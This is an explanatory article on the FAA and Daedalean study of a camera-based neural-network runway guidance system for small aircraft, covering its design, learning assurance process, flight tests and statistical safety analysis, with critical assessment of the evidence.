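# Daedalean and the FAA's study of neural network landing guidance for small aircraft

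## The project, the landing system and the learning assurance process

From September 2020 to September 2021, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, and Daedalean, a Zurich company that builds autonomous flight control software, studied a camera-based system for guiding small aircraft towards a runway. Daedalean had developed the prototype, called the Visual Landing System (VLS). It contains two neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of hand-written rules. One finds the runway in the camera picture, the other measures its shape, and ordinary software turns the measurements into the aircraft's position. The partners were interested in both the system and a method for showing a regulator that such software is fit to fly.

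The project's technical report, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), cites European figures in which landings account for 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes, with human error in about 20%. It adds that more than 90% of accidents happen in weather good enough to fly by eye, though most private pilots choose to fly in such weather. Larger airports often have an instrument landing system (ILS), which guides pilots down with radio beams from the ground, but the study assumed runways without one. Satellite navigation needs no equipment at the airport, but it has outages, and an attacker can jam or fake the signal. A camera needs no outside signal, so it can keep working when satellite navigation fails.

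The partners set five goals. The first was to evaluate Daedalean's networks on landing guidance for general aviation (broadly, private flying, which in the US comes under the FAA's Part 91 rules), as a low-risk first case. The second was to test whether Daedalean's development method, the W-shaped process, could satisfy the intent of the FAA's certification processes. The third was to inform FAA policy on machine learning, and the fourth was to find out whether camera guidance could back up GPS when the signal is lost, faked or unreliable. The fifth was to inform future requirements for Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment, the FAA's term for devices that owners fit for extra safety although no rule requires them.

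The resulting report, DOT/FAA/TC-21/48, is 140 pages long and dated 27 November 2021. The FAA made it public on 23 May 2022, according to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA on Neural Network-Based* (2022), a reprint of the company's press release. The FAA's research centre in Atlantic City sponsored the work, but the documentation page lists Daedalean as the performing organization, and a notice at the front attributes the findings to the authors and adds that the document "does not constitute FAA policy". Daedalean therefore wrote the evaluation of a system it had built and a process it had helped to devise. FAA experts took part in the project and observed the flights, which provides some check on the work but does not make the report's findings the FAA's own.

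### Two uses and a narrow range of conditions

Daedalean described two uses for the VLS. In the first, it advises a pilot. A cockpit display outlines the suitable runways in the camera picture, the pilot picks one, and the system shows how far the aircraft is above, below or to one side of the intended descent path, much as an ILS display would. The second use is full autonomy, with no human involvement. The flight plan specifies the runway, and the VLS sends the aircraft's position and its deviation from the path to the autopilot. Balduzzi and colleagues left this use outside the scope of their failure analysis and worked through it only as an example.

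The difference matters because aviation authorities demand more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Engineers assign each function a design assurance level (DAL), which determines how rigorously it must be developed. Level A is for functions whose failure could have catastrophic effects, B for hazardous effects, C for major, D for minor, and E for no effect on safety. Balduzzi and colleagues gave runway detection level D in both uses. They gave landing guidance, and the monitoring that should catch bad guidance, level C with a pilot and level A without one. The same networks would therefore need far stronger evidence to fly the aircraft than to advise a pilot.

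Both uses have the same operating limits. Guidance can begin 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) from the threshold, the near end of the runway, and stops at 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 m). On an ordinary three-degree descent, the aircraft is then roughly 100 feet up and has yet to land, so the word "Autoland" in the report's title overstates what the studied system covers. The prototype gave guidance down to touchdown, but the study excludes the final stretch.

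Within those distances the aircraft must be on a descent path of between 2.5 and 8 degrees and less than 5 degrees off to the side. Its heading must be within 30 degrees of the runway's direction, with less than 20 degrees of pitch and less than 30 degrees of roll. The sun must be more than 5 degrees above the horizon, and visibility must be more than 4 km. The runway must have a hard surface and clear centreline and number markings, and it must be listed in an onboard database. The system is not intended to choose between parallel runways or to guide an aircraft that has lost its engine.

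A pilot can also see the runway in all these conditions. Errors are therefore less serious when the system is only advisory, since the pilot can compare the display with the view through the windscreen. But the system offers no help at night or in fog, when a pilot would want it most.

### From camera frame to position

The camera takes six frames a second, each of 12.3 megapixels (3,000 by 4,096). The first network, the runway detector, receives the whole frame and returns a box and a confidence score for each runway it finds. The detector processes each frame separately, so it can miss a runway in one frame or mark something else as a runway in the next.

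A tracker, written as conventional software, smooths the detections across frames. It predicts where each previously detected runway should appear in the new frame, allowing for the camera's movement, and assigns a new box to that runway if the box is close enough to the predicted position. A runway can be selected only once it has enough detections and high enough confidence. The tracker drops a runway after too many frames without a detection.

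After the pilot or the flight plan specifies a runway and the system matches it to the database, the software expands the detector's box around the runway to three times its size, crops the image to that area and rescales the crop to 128 × 128 pixels. The second network, the runway extractor, receives only this crop.

The extractor takes six measurements from the crop. Two are the coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if extended to the horizon. Three are angles that describe how the runway lies and narrows in the image. The last is the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the threshold. The system estimates the aircraft's pose, which also consists of six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. Six well-chosen measurements are therefore enough to recover it, apart from scale.

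Daedalean did not rely on measuring the runway's four corners because trees or weather can hide them. A small error in locating one corner also produces a large error in the estimated altitude, because that estimate depends on the angle between the runway's two long edges.

The extractor is in fact four networks of the same design, each with about 2.25 million adjustable parameters, which Daedalean trained in the same way from different random starting points. Each network returns its six measurements plus 21 numbers that encode how large the errors in them are likely to be and how those errors vary together. Software averages the four sets of measurements. The uncertainty it reports has two parts:

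- the average of the errors that the four networks predict, which reflects how hard the image is to measure (*aleatoric* uncertainty);
- the scatter among their four answers, which reflects gaps in what training has taught them (*epistemic* uncertainty).

A distant runway should raise the first part of the uncertainty, because a few blurred pixels contain little information. An unfamiliar kind of scene should raise the second, because networks that weren't trained on relevant examples tend to produce different estimates. But the four networks may still produce similar estimates in such a scene, since they share a design and a training method, and Balduzzi and colleagues accept that developers must justify the claim that such networks don't fail in the same ways. The combined uncertainty also feeds an out-of-distribution check, which is meant to reject images unlike those the system was developed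 for.

Ordinary software then uses a fixed formula to convert the six measurements into a pose. A single camera records directions but not distances, so a runway 23 m wide seen from 1 km away looks identical to one twice as wide and twice as long seen from twice the distance and twice the height. To determine the scale, the VLS looks up the selected runway's real width in its database.

The safety argument depends on the database as much as on the networks, because a wrong database entry produces a wrong position even when both networks work perfectly. The calculated direction from the threshold to the aircraft is still correct, but the distance and height are wrong in proportion to the error. If the runway width is entered as 5% too large, the calculated position is 5% too far away and 5% too high.

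The last component is a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements with a prediction of how something moves. The filter predicts where a descending aircraft should be at the time of the new frame and combines this with the pose just computed, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If the network understated its own errors, the filter would therefore give too much weight to bad measurements. The system outputs the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its vertical and sideways deviation from the descent path, each with an uncertainty and a validity flag. A second database entry, the runway's slope, is used to correct the altitude and the descent path.

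Because the network only takes measurements and a separate formula converts them into a pose, a person can check the network's output without knowing how it was produced. The six measurements define an outline that the display can draw over the runway, showing whether the network has found the right shape. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a visually correct outline guarantees a correct pose, provided the database is right. That seems too strong when the aircraft is far from the runway. The runway's edges are then almost parallel in the picture and, as they note elsewhere, a minor error in the angle between them can cause a large error in the pose.

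### Why a trained network needs different evidence

Developers of conventional airborne software follow a standard called DO-178C. They break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for each system and then for each piece of software, write the code, and verify the result level by level back up to the aircraft. Engineers draw this sequence as a V. The safety argument depends on a reviewer being able to trace any line of code to the requirement it serves.

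Nobody can do this with a neural network. It has millions of parameters, and no single one corresponds to a requirement or means anything to a reader. What the network does depends on the images it trained on, the labels people gave those images, and training software that is not installed on the aircraft. A mistake in any of these can affect the network in flight without appearing in the flight code. According to Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, an announcement of Daedalean's first joint report with the European regulator, the existing rules offered no means of compliance for machine learning, meaning no accepted way to show that such a system meets a safety requirement.

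Learning assurance, the alternative that Daedalean proposed, replaces the tracing of code with an argument about generalization, which is how well a model's measured performance carries over to data it has not seen. A network can score perfectly on its training images by memorizing them and still fail on a new runway, so a regulator needs to know how much worse the network performs on new images than on those it was trained on.

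Statistical learning theory gives the question a precise form. Let E_in be the model's average error on its training examples, which developers can measure, and E_out its average error over everything it could meet in operation, which they cannot. A typical result then reads:

P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the gap that the developers are willing to tolerate, and δ is the risk that the statement is false. If δ is 0.01, at least 99% of randomly drawn training sets would yield a model whose true error exceeds its measured error by less than ε. For a given family of models, ε shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. More complex families generally need more data for the same guarantee.

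Such a bound holds only if the training examples are a fair random sample of the operating space, the full range of inputs and conditions for which the system is meant to work. Pictures from a limited number of flights may not be such a sample. The bound also applies only to the average error, and the error on a particular approach could still be large even when the average is small, so the bound can only be one part of a safety case.

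Developers also check generalization directly, by dividing their data into three sets. The network learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the network, and because they keep the versions that score well, the validation scores gradually come to overstate how well the network handles new data. They therefore keep a third set, the test set, untouched until the final check. Ideally, a separate team builds the test set from the written requirements alone, which also shows whether those requirements describe the operating space clearly enough for someone else to follow.

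### The W-shaped process

Daedalean developed the process with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in two joint projects, which produced the *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN) reports. The first project, from July 2019 to March 2020, defined the W-shaped process, examined generalization, and proposed a way to account for neural networks in safety assessments, with visual landing guidance as its worked example. EASA described its report as a first major step in defining learning assurance.

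The second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, took up questions the first had left open. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the current edition of its report, covers moving a trained model onto aircraft hardware, methods for explaining a network's outputs, and runtime checks and filters, this time using a system that detects other aircraft. EASA (2021) acknowledged that it drew on both projects when drafting its first guidance on machine learning. However, the second report carries a disclaimer that it is neither binding advice nor grounds for expecting any future approval.

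The V becomes a W because engineers in effect build a network twice, first in training and then again for the aircraft's computer. The process starts with requirements, as in conventional development. Engineers decide where a network belongs in the system, justify the choice, and separate the requirements for ordinary software from those for the network. In the VLS, for example, the software must finish one run of the extractor in under 5 milliseconds, and the network must handle runways between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away. The distance requirement determines which images the team must collect.

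Data management comes next. The team has to define the operating space and justify the definition, find a way to recognize inputs that fall outside it, and produce the three datasets, which must be independent of one another and accurately labeled. Much of the later argument depends on this step, since every guarantee holds only inside the defined operating space. The process doesn't fix the amount of data, which depends on the complexity of the model and the performance the system needs.

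During learning process management, before training begins, developers set the performance measures and their target values, the candidate network designs, the training method, and the computers and software that will run it. Setting targets first stops developers from settling for whatever the network achieves.

Model training then produces a single chosen model and a record detailed enough to reproduce it. The record must include evidence that the training and validation sets contained no test images, that the measures and targets stayed the same throughout, and that each experiment had a stated purpose.

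Learning process verification, at the middle peak of the W, is the first time the model is run on the test set. This step must measure the gap between the model's performance in development and on the test set, and produce an account of where and why the model fails for use in the safety assessment. It also covers how robust the model is to small changes in the image and which parts of the image drive its output. Daedalean did not prepare a test set for the FAA project, on the grounds that the system was still in its design phase, and used validation images instead.

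The second dip of the W begins with model implementation. Engineers usually train the model on graphics processors running commercial software, but a certified aircraft would probably carry a different kind of chip with custom software. They therefore convert the model to run on the aircraft's system, and may also compress it by rounding its parameters or deleting some of them. Because the converted model differs slightly from the one tested earlier, they repeat the performance checks on it during inference model verification and integration. They also check its running time and memory use, and work out how the network's errors pass through the filters that follow it.

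Independent data and learning verification reviews all the preceding steps. It must confirm that the test data stayed out of development, that the datasets match the requirements, and that no unexplained differences remain between the trained model and the installed one. The last step, verification of the system's requirements, is conventional, like the first. Teams may go back a step, for instance to collect more images when training falls short, but they must then show that doing so has not undermined the guarantees. EASA has since revised the process, according to its *MLEAP Final Report*, from a later research project on methods for approving machine learning.

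## What the flight tests and image data showed

Daedalean's evidence on how well the VLS works came from a day of test flights and a large collection of labeled runway images. The flights took place on 31 March 2021 at airports on Florida's Atlantic coast. A pilot from Avidyne, an avionics company that works with Daedalean, flew a Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing. Two FAA observers on board watched the system's output on a tablet, and others followed by video link.

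Balduzzi and colleagues count eighteen approaches over two flights. The first flight took off at 12:37 in clear weather. The second took off at 18:06, so its later approaches fell during and after sunset. For training data, Daedalean had recorded 25 approaches to runway 10 at Sebastian Municipal Airport, two to runway 23 there, and none to the parallel runways 12L and 12R at Vero Beach. The networks do not learn in flight, so repeated approaches to Vero Beach did not train them on its runways.

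The FAA observers had no numerical pass mark. They noted whether the outline on the display fitted the runway, how far away the system detected it, whether the system lost it again, and whether the guidance agreed with Avidyne's own display. For the later analysis, Daedalean compared the VLS with recorded GPS positions, which it assumed to be accurate to 10 m. This is a coarse reference because, at 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold, a 10 m height error changes the measured deviation from the descent path by almost 0.4 degrees. The VLS also used GPS to help select the runway before each approach, so the flights did not test it as a backup for a complete loss of GPS.

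### Successes and failures in the air

On the first approach to Sebastian's runway 10, the VLS began guidance 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of GPS for most of a four-degree descent. The descent angle also stayed within 0.3 degrees on the first evening approach to Vero Beach's runway 12R, which was not in the networks' training data, although the sun was shining into the camera. The system also performed well on an eight-degree descent to Melbourne, the steepest its operating limits allow. Balduzzi and colleagues report the 0.3-degree figure only for individual approaches and give no average error over all of them.

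On two approaches during the first flight, the pilot turned sharply to stress the system, and both times it lost track of the runway for a few seconds. This happened because the onboard computer was slow and could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds, or on about one in eight images. Between runs, the software used the rotation of the image to estimate where the runway had moved, and in a hard turn that estimate could drift too far. Balduzzi and colleagues expect faster hardware to make such losses highly unlikely, but they did not test it in flight.

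Two of the four approaches to Vero Beach's runway 12L failed because the parallel runway came into view first, the detector reported several runways, and the system never settled on the right one. In a production version, the pilot would confirm the choice of runway. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river because two bridges across it resembled the ends of a runway.

On the first approach to runway 12R, the VLS underestimated its distance from the runway and its height because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong. Its estimate of the descent angle was still correct. A single camera needs a known dimension to determine scale, so better training would not have prevented the error.

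The system also had trouble in low light. On the first evening approach to Sebastian's runway 23, it engaged at 1.4 nautical miles. That distance shrank as the light faded but stayed above one nautical mile. On the final landing at Melbourne, the system never detected the runway. The FAA pilots reported that they could see a runway in the evening conditions when the system could not detect it. The camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than the view through the windscreen. The Melbourne landing was well outside the system's daylight limits, so it does not count against the stated design.

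The company's publicity was more flattering. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean's Visual Landing System* (2021), the text for a video of eight of the landings, describes the sharp turns as attempts to make the system lose the runway and concludes that "VLS won." Future Transport News' *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, a reprint of the company's 2022 statement, emphasizes that the system spotted an unfamiliar runway from almost 5 km away and mentions no failures.

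### Two conflicting accounts of the flights

The report by Balduzzi and colleagues gives conflicting counts of the approaches on each flight. The chapter describing the flights lists nine for the first and eleven for the second, including the final landing of each at Melbourne. Without those two landings, the total is eighteen. The appendix of flight recordings lists eleven for the first flight and nine for the second.

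The appendix has probably swapped the two flights. For the second flight, it lists lost locks on approaches 2 and 4 and runway-tracking failures on approaches 6 and 8, which the chapter lists for the first. But a swap does not explain why the appendix places sixteen approaches at Vero Beach and the chapter only seven.

The conflict matters most for approaches 6 and 8. According to the chapter, the system estimated that its uncertainty was very high and gave no guidance. According to the appendix, it locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. If these are the same approaches, the chapter describes a safe failure and the appendix a dangerous one, because a pilot given wrong guidance has to notice the error before landing by eye. The appendix adds that the current version easily detects this situation and withholds guidance, but that version was not on the aircraft.

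The appendix also lists one approach on which the system found several runways but locked on to none, and two on which the database caused wrong heights and distances. The report's summary states that the system performed well and that its failures "were well understood". Most of the causes are clear, but even by the chapter's account, four of the first eight approaches included a lost lock or no guidance. For two of those four, the report doesn't make clear what information the pilot got from the system.

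### What the prototype lacked

Daedalean had not finished the out-of-distribution check and flew with it switched off. This check should have stopped the system from following a river or a patch of ground beside a runway. According to a later chapter of the report, the monitoring needed to detect a loss of guidance did not yet exist either. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the system detected its own poor state on approaches 6 and 8, though the flown version had some extra monitoring logic that the report does not describe.

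A regulator also could not have certified the equipment. The networks ran on a commercial graphics processor, a choice Balduzzi and colleagues attribute to lack of time. The flight software ran on Linux as an experimental platform, and Daedalean never meant it to satisfy DO-178C. The flights therefore tested the basic idea of camera guidance under real conditions, but not the move to certifiable hardware that the W-shaped process requires.

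### The image collection

The flights covered a few runways on a single day. The image collection is much broader, with over 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States. People marked the runway in each real image, so Daedalean could measure the runway extractor's errors directly. A trained annotator needs about 20 seconds per image, or about 1,100 hours for all of them.

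The images are less varied than their number suggests. A typical approach in Florida lasted about 90 seconds and produced 540 pictures, each almost identical to the one before. At that rate, 200,000 images cover about 370 approaches. Roughly a tenth of the images came from three collection flights that Daedalean made in Florida to prepare for the tests. The good results on Sebastian's runway 10 therefore show how the system performs on a runway its developers prepared for.

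To keep the labels accurate, Daedalean separated the people who made them from the people who used them. The development team wrote the instructions, and the annotation team marked the runways. An inspector from the development team then checked a small random sample and accepted or rejected the whole batch, without correcting individual labels. Consistent mistakes are the most harmful because the network learns to repeat them, and testing it against the same faulty labels does not expose the problem. Checks against an independent source, such as GPS tracks, can catch some of these mistakes.

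Daedalean added 30,000 synthetic images, which its Imaginator software rendered from terrain data and aerial photographs. It also cropped, rotated, mirrored and recoloured the training images, and slightly shifted their viewpoint, to produce about 100 million training examples. These changes train the network to handle different angles and lighting, but add no new runways.

To see how well the data covered the permitted flight positions, Balduzzi and colleagues divided each of three position measurements into ten intervals, making a grid of 1,000 cells. About 700 cells contained data. Many of the empty ones represent positions that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep descent far to one side of the runway. But a cell counts as filled even if it contains only one image, and the grid does not cover weather, light or scenery. The collection had too few images in poor weather and none of desert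 surroundings or runways wider than 50 m. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that the collection was not complete enough.

Daedalean stored the images on its own servers, which makes it hard for other groups to repeat the measurements. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper that presents datasets for landing research, notes that studies in this field typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator and rarely describe their datasets in detail. Balduzzi and colleagues did state what their dataset lacked.

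### Familiar and unfamiliar runways

Daedalean used six validation sets of about 2,000 images each. One is a random sample of real images, some taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. Another is synthetic. Three contain whole approaches that Daedalean left out of training, at Buochs in Switzerland, Brno in the Czech Republic and Valkaria in Florida, but the training data included other approaches to the same runways. Only the sixth set contains runways that Daedalean left out of training entirely.

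The table below gives the errors in the vertical position of the vanishing point, one of the extractor's six measurements. The last column is the share of errors no larger than the standard deviation the network predicted. This should be about 68% if the predicted standard deviations are accurate and the errors follow a normal distribution. The figures come from partway through training, after 275 rounds out of a usual maximum of 1,000, so the finished network may have done better.

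| Validation set | Median error (pixels) | 95% of errors below (pixels) | Within one predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 1.6 | 16.8 | 73% |
| Synthetic images | 0.5 | 4.8 | 88% |
| Buochs, new approaches | 1.0 | 15.9 | 81% |
| Florida, new approaches | 1.3 | 6.4 | 54% |
| Brno, new approaches | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
| Excluded runways | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

The median error on excluded runways was about ten times that on the random real images. The median error in the distance to the threshold in the image rose similarly, from 1.6 to 17.3 pixels. The errors on excluded runways also tended to be in the same direction, which matters because the Kalman filter can smooth out random errors from frame to frame but cannot remove a constant one.

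Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized some aspects of its training runways. They found that it generalized well only to new pictures of those runways, with Brno as an exception. They suggest collecting images of more runways, simplifying the model or altering the training images more aggressively.

The network's poor estimates of its own errors are at least as worrying as the errors themselves. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, a share of 23% would mean they were typically more than three times as large as the network predicted. The Kalman filter would then give bad measurements too much weight. The out-of-distribution check might also let them through, since one version relies on the same uncertainty estimate. The report does not state whether the figures come from one network or from the combined output of all four. Figures from a single network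 would leave out the disagreement between networks, which is the part of the uncertainty that should grow on an unfamiliar runway.

Later researchers have focused on this weakness. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) treats well-calibrated uncertainty as a functional requirement when a Kalman filter uses a camera's position estimates. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a network trained to predict its own errors accurately and a check, adapted from satellite navigation, that rejects faulty outputs during flight.

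Balduzzi and colleagues also inspected the images with the largest errors and found three causes. Some runways were so far away that they were small and blurred, some were closer than the system's limits allow, and some had wrong labels, in which case the network could be right. They conclude that they understand the worst errors and that these errors show no unexpected bias. That conclusion fits individual bad images better than it fits the excluded runways, where they had found a bias across the whole set.

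The good approaches at Vero Beach show that the system can work on runways its networks were not trained on. The flight results may look better than these figures because there were only a handful of approaches, all at one airport, or because the flown networks were better than the snapshot. The image data give more reason to doubt that the system would work reliably on unfamiliar runways.

### The missing test set

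The error figures above all come from validation images, because Daedalean made no test set. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that the design was at an early stage and that a suitable test set would have required time, money and staff. They considered the validation results a reasonable estimate of performance on new data.

But validation scores tend to overstate a network's performance, because developers use them to choose between versions. Even the excluded runways, which the network never trained on, are no longer an independent check if developers keep making changes until the scores on them improve. The random real images have a further weakness, since a network can score well on them by memorizing nearly identical training images.

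No separate team built a test set from the written requirements, so the project also missed a chance to find gaps in the requirements. The later review, which should confirm that no test data leaked into development, had little to check. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that test recordings stay unlabeled until the final check. This is a sensible safeguard, but the project never reached that check.

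### The blurring experiments

The extractor could score well by measuring the runway's edges, as intended, or by relying on a nearby road or building that happens to be in the training pictures. Some use of the surroundings is legitimate. For example, the horizon helps to determine the aircraft's orientation, and any line parallel to the runway leads to the same vanishing point. To find out which parts of the picture mattered, Balduzzi and colleagues blurred different parts and measured how the calculated pose changed. They used blurring because a black patch would make the image even less like a real one, and the network might fail for that reason alone.

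In one experiment, the researchers moved a blurred square of 8 × 8 pixels across the 128 × 128 crop and recorded how the network's output changed at each position. The network was most sensitive to the runway, especially its corners and lines, and to the horizon. But on the approach to Buochs, the surroundings became more important as the aircraft got closer.

In the other experiment, Balduzzi and colleagues followed whole approaches to Buochs, Brno and Valkaria and blurred the runway, the background or the entire picture. Blurring the runway nearly always increased the errors much more than blurring the background, as expected if the network mainly uses the runway. Each approach had exceptions, which they marked for further study. At Valkaria, the exception in the descent-path error lasted from 58 to 38 seconds before the aircraft reached the threshold, about a third of the approach shown.

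These results are good evidence against the crudest shortcut, in which the network ignores the runway and recognizes the scenery. They are much weaker evidence against memorization. All three runways were in the training data, so the experiments did not cover the unfamiliar runways where the network performed worst. Blurring a runway would also make the network fail whether it had memorized that runway's appearance or learned to measure runways in general. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can show whether a network uses the right features but cannot establish that it will work on new data.

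*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) argues that testing on held-out data cannot be enough for an assurance case. It examines the features that a landing network computes between the image and its answer, instead of only changing the input. This could help separate general measurement from memorization, although the paper acknowledges that fully explaining a deep network's decisions is not yet possible.

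## What the performance calculations and hazard analysis establish

With no test set and only a day of flights, Daedalean needed another way to argue that the VLS is accurate enough. Balduzzi and colleagues first put a statistical limit on the runway extractor's average error and test whether the system can reject images to which the limit doesn't apply. They then calculate how errors in the image become errors in the aircraft's position, and simulate how well the Kalman filter smooths them out. Comparing the result with the harm that bad guidance could do should show whether the system is safe enough. They call the analysis limited in scope but say it provides "all the elements for a complete safety assessment".

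### A limit on the average error

Generalization bounds based on the complexity of the model and the amount of training data are usually too weak to be useful for large networks. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a bound by Wenda Zhou and colleagues that guarantees little more than 5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark, for a network whose measured accuracy was 65%. Balduzzi's team therefore chose a simpler bound that needs only the network's errors on images kept out of training.

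The calculation first divides each error by the standard deviation that the network predicted for it. A normalized error of 2 means the measurement was wrong by twice the predicted standard deviation. If the predictions are right, the normalized errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose that n normalized errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with true mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their average then follows a normal distribution around μ with standard deviation σ/√n. The probability that it lies within ε of μ is erf(ε√n / (√2·σ)), where erf is the error function, which gives the area under the middle of a bell curve. Setting this probability to 1 − δ and solving for ε gives the limit:

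ε = √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

Balduzzi and colleagues set n to 1,000,000 and δ to 10⁻⁷/12. They divide by twelve because they set limits on both the mean and the spread of all six measurements, and the total risk that any of these limits fails is then at most 10⁻⁷. With this δ, the inverse error function is about 4.07. They do not know σ, so they assume it is below 5, which gives an ε of 1.414 × 5 × 4.07 / 1,000, or about 0.029.

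The average normalized error for the vanishing point's horizontal position was 0.284, so the true mean should lie between 0.255 and 0.313. The corresponding ranges exclude zero for four of the six measurements. Taken at face value, this means the extractor has small constant errors, less than a third of the predicted standard deviation. The Kalman filter, however, assumes that there are none, and Balduzzi and colleagues call that assumption valid.

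### What the limit takes for granted

Balduzzi and colleagues did not have a million test images, so they took the averages from about 12,000 validation images and assumed "optimistically" that a million test images would give the same values. They also left out one runway because its errors were clearly biased and would have shifted the descent angle in the later simulations. They attribute the bias to a lack of training data. But a pilot using the system at a new airport would often be landing on a runway that also lacked training data, so the limit describes the network's performance on runways where it already works well.

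The formula also treats every image as independent, although consecutive frames are nearly identical. As explained below, the extractor's errors persist for about 3 seconds, or 18 frames. The table shows how the limit changes with the number of independent images when σ and δ are held constant.

| Images counted as independent | Basis | Limit on the mean normalized error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | The assumed test set | ±0.029 |
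| 55,600 | A million frames, with one counted every 3 seconds | ±0.12 |
| 12,000 | The validation images Daedalean had | ±0.26 |

The last row is still generous because many of the validation images come from the same few approaches. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, plus about six weeks of work by 20 annotators. A camera taking 30 frames a second would need only 9 hours, they add, but the images would be less varied. The formula doesn't account for the reduced variety and gives ±0.029 in both cases. Counting only one frame every 3 seconds would give about ±0.27 for the 9 hours.

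These limits are wider than necessary if σ is much smaller than 5, and the measured values were between 0.5 and 0.75. If σ were 1, 12,000 independent images would be enough to give ±0.05. The choice of runways is therefore a bigger problem than the number of images, because pictures of familiar runways, however many there are, cannot limit the error on unfamiliar ones.

Like any such bound, the limit covers only the average error. That error is measured relative to the network's predicted uncertainty, so if the network predicts a standard deviation of 20 pixels, a normalized error of 0.3 is 6 pixels.

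The errors fit the assumed normal distribution fairly well in the middle of the range and departed from it mostly at the extremes, where the dangerous errors are. The measured standard deviations also show that the four networks together predicted larger errors than they made. The earlier figures for excluded runways showed the opposite, and the difference is probably because the pooled data come mainly from familiar runways. Balduzzi and colleagues had expected four such similar networks to understate their uncertainty, and they suggest that the overestimate may be a sign of instability in the models.

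### Rejecting unsuitable images

The limit doesn't apply to images unlike those used to calculate it, so the VLS needs to reject them. Some of its planned checks are simple rules in ordinary software. The software would measure each image's brightness, contrast and sharpness. It would also check that the aircraft is within the operating limits, using a rough position from another source, such as satellite navigation and motion sensors. If that position comes from GPS, the check is unreliable whenever GPS is, which is when the VLS is supposed to serve as a backup.

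Another check uses the extractor's uncertainty. The combined output of the four networks includes a six-by-six covariance matrix. The software rescales the entries by typical values from training, so that pixels and degrees become comparable, and reduces the matrix to one score that rises with uncertainty. It rejects an image if the score is above a threshold, which Balduzzi and colleagues set at 0.66 times the 99th percentile of the training scores.

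They tested the check on validation images and on crops that the runway detector had wrongly marked as runways during flights. The reported precision was 0.986 and the recall 0.964. The "positive" class must be the images that the check accepts, because recall rises with the threshold. The convention is reversed in the accompanying text, where a wrongly rejected runway counts as a false positive. The check therefore accepted 96.4% of real runway images, and 98.6% of the images it accepted were real runways.

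The share of false detections that the check caught matters most for safety, but neither figure measures it. That share depends on the mix of images in the test, which Balduzzi and colleagues do not give. The check would have let through about 1.4% of the false runways if the test had equal numbers of real and false ones, and about 14% if it had ten real runways for every false one.

They also chose the threshold to maximize the product of precision and recall on these images, so the figures probably overstate how well the check works. Most of the runways it wrongly rejected were hard to see, very far away or very close. The test did not include damaged images or approaches outside the operating conditions, although Balduzzi and colleagues list both among the cases an evaluation should cover.

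### From image errors to position errors

Small errors in the image can produce large errors in the position. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how errors in each measurement affect the distance, height, descent angle and sideways angle for an aircraft flying parallel to a runway 30 m wide. Within 1 km and in line with the runway, measurement errors had very little effect on the distance, height and descent angle. Farther away or off to one side, errors in two of the three measured angles could have a large effect. The plots cut off at 200 m for positions and 1 degree for angles, so they don't show how large the worst errors are. The analysis also stops at 3 km from the runway, although guidance can begin at 3.7 km.

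To test how well the filter reduced these errors, they simulated two approaches from 3 km away, one straight and one with sideways swings of about 200 m. At each moment, the simulation calculated the six correct measurements, added random errors and converted the result into a pose. Without a filter, the position was noisy, especially on the curved approach. A moving average over 2 seconds reduced the noise but left some large errors on the curved approach. The Kalman filter left no large errors on either approach in 20 runs of each.

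This supports the choice of filter but does not establish how accurate the system is. Balduzzi and colleagues show the results only as graphs and acknowledge that a complete analysis would need a very large number of approaches. They also do not explain how they chose the size of the simulated errors. Converting the normalized errors to pixels or degrees requires multiplying them by a standard deviation that the network predicts from images, and the simulation has no images.

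Real errors also last longer than the simulated ones. The simulation drew a new, independent error for every frame. On the training approaches, however, the correlation time, which is roughly how far apart two frames must be before their errors count as unrelated, averaged between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds for five of the measurements. It reached 6 seconds for one of the angles on one approach to Buochs.

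At six frames a second, a 3-second error correlation makes 18 frames about as informative as one independent frame. A long average of such frames is about four times less precise (the square root of 18) than one with independent errors. A filter that ignores this correlation will underestimate its uncertainty. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend including the correlation in the analysis or using a filter designed for it, but they did neither in the simulations.

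### Keeping track of the runway

The calculations for the runway detector rely even more on the assumption of independence. Balduzzi and colleagues consider a detector that misses the runway in 10% of frames over 5 minutes, or 1,800 frames. If the tracker drops the runway after five misses in a row, the chance of losing it at least once is about 0.016. If it drops the runway only after ten, the chance is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

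A run of five misses begins at a given frame with probability 0.9 × 0.1⁵, or 0.000009, and there are about 1,800 frames at which it could begin. Requiring one more consecutive miss makes the loss ten times less likely, but only if a miss in one frame doesn't change the chance of a miss in the next.

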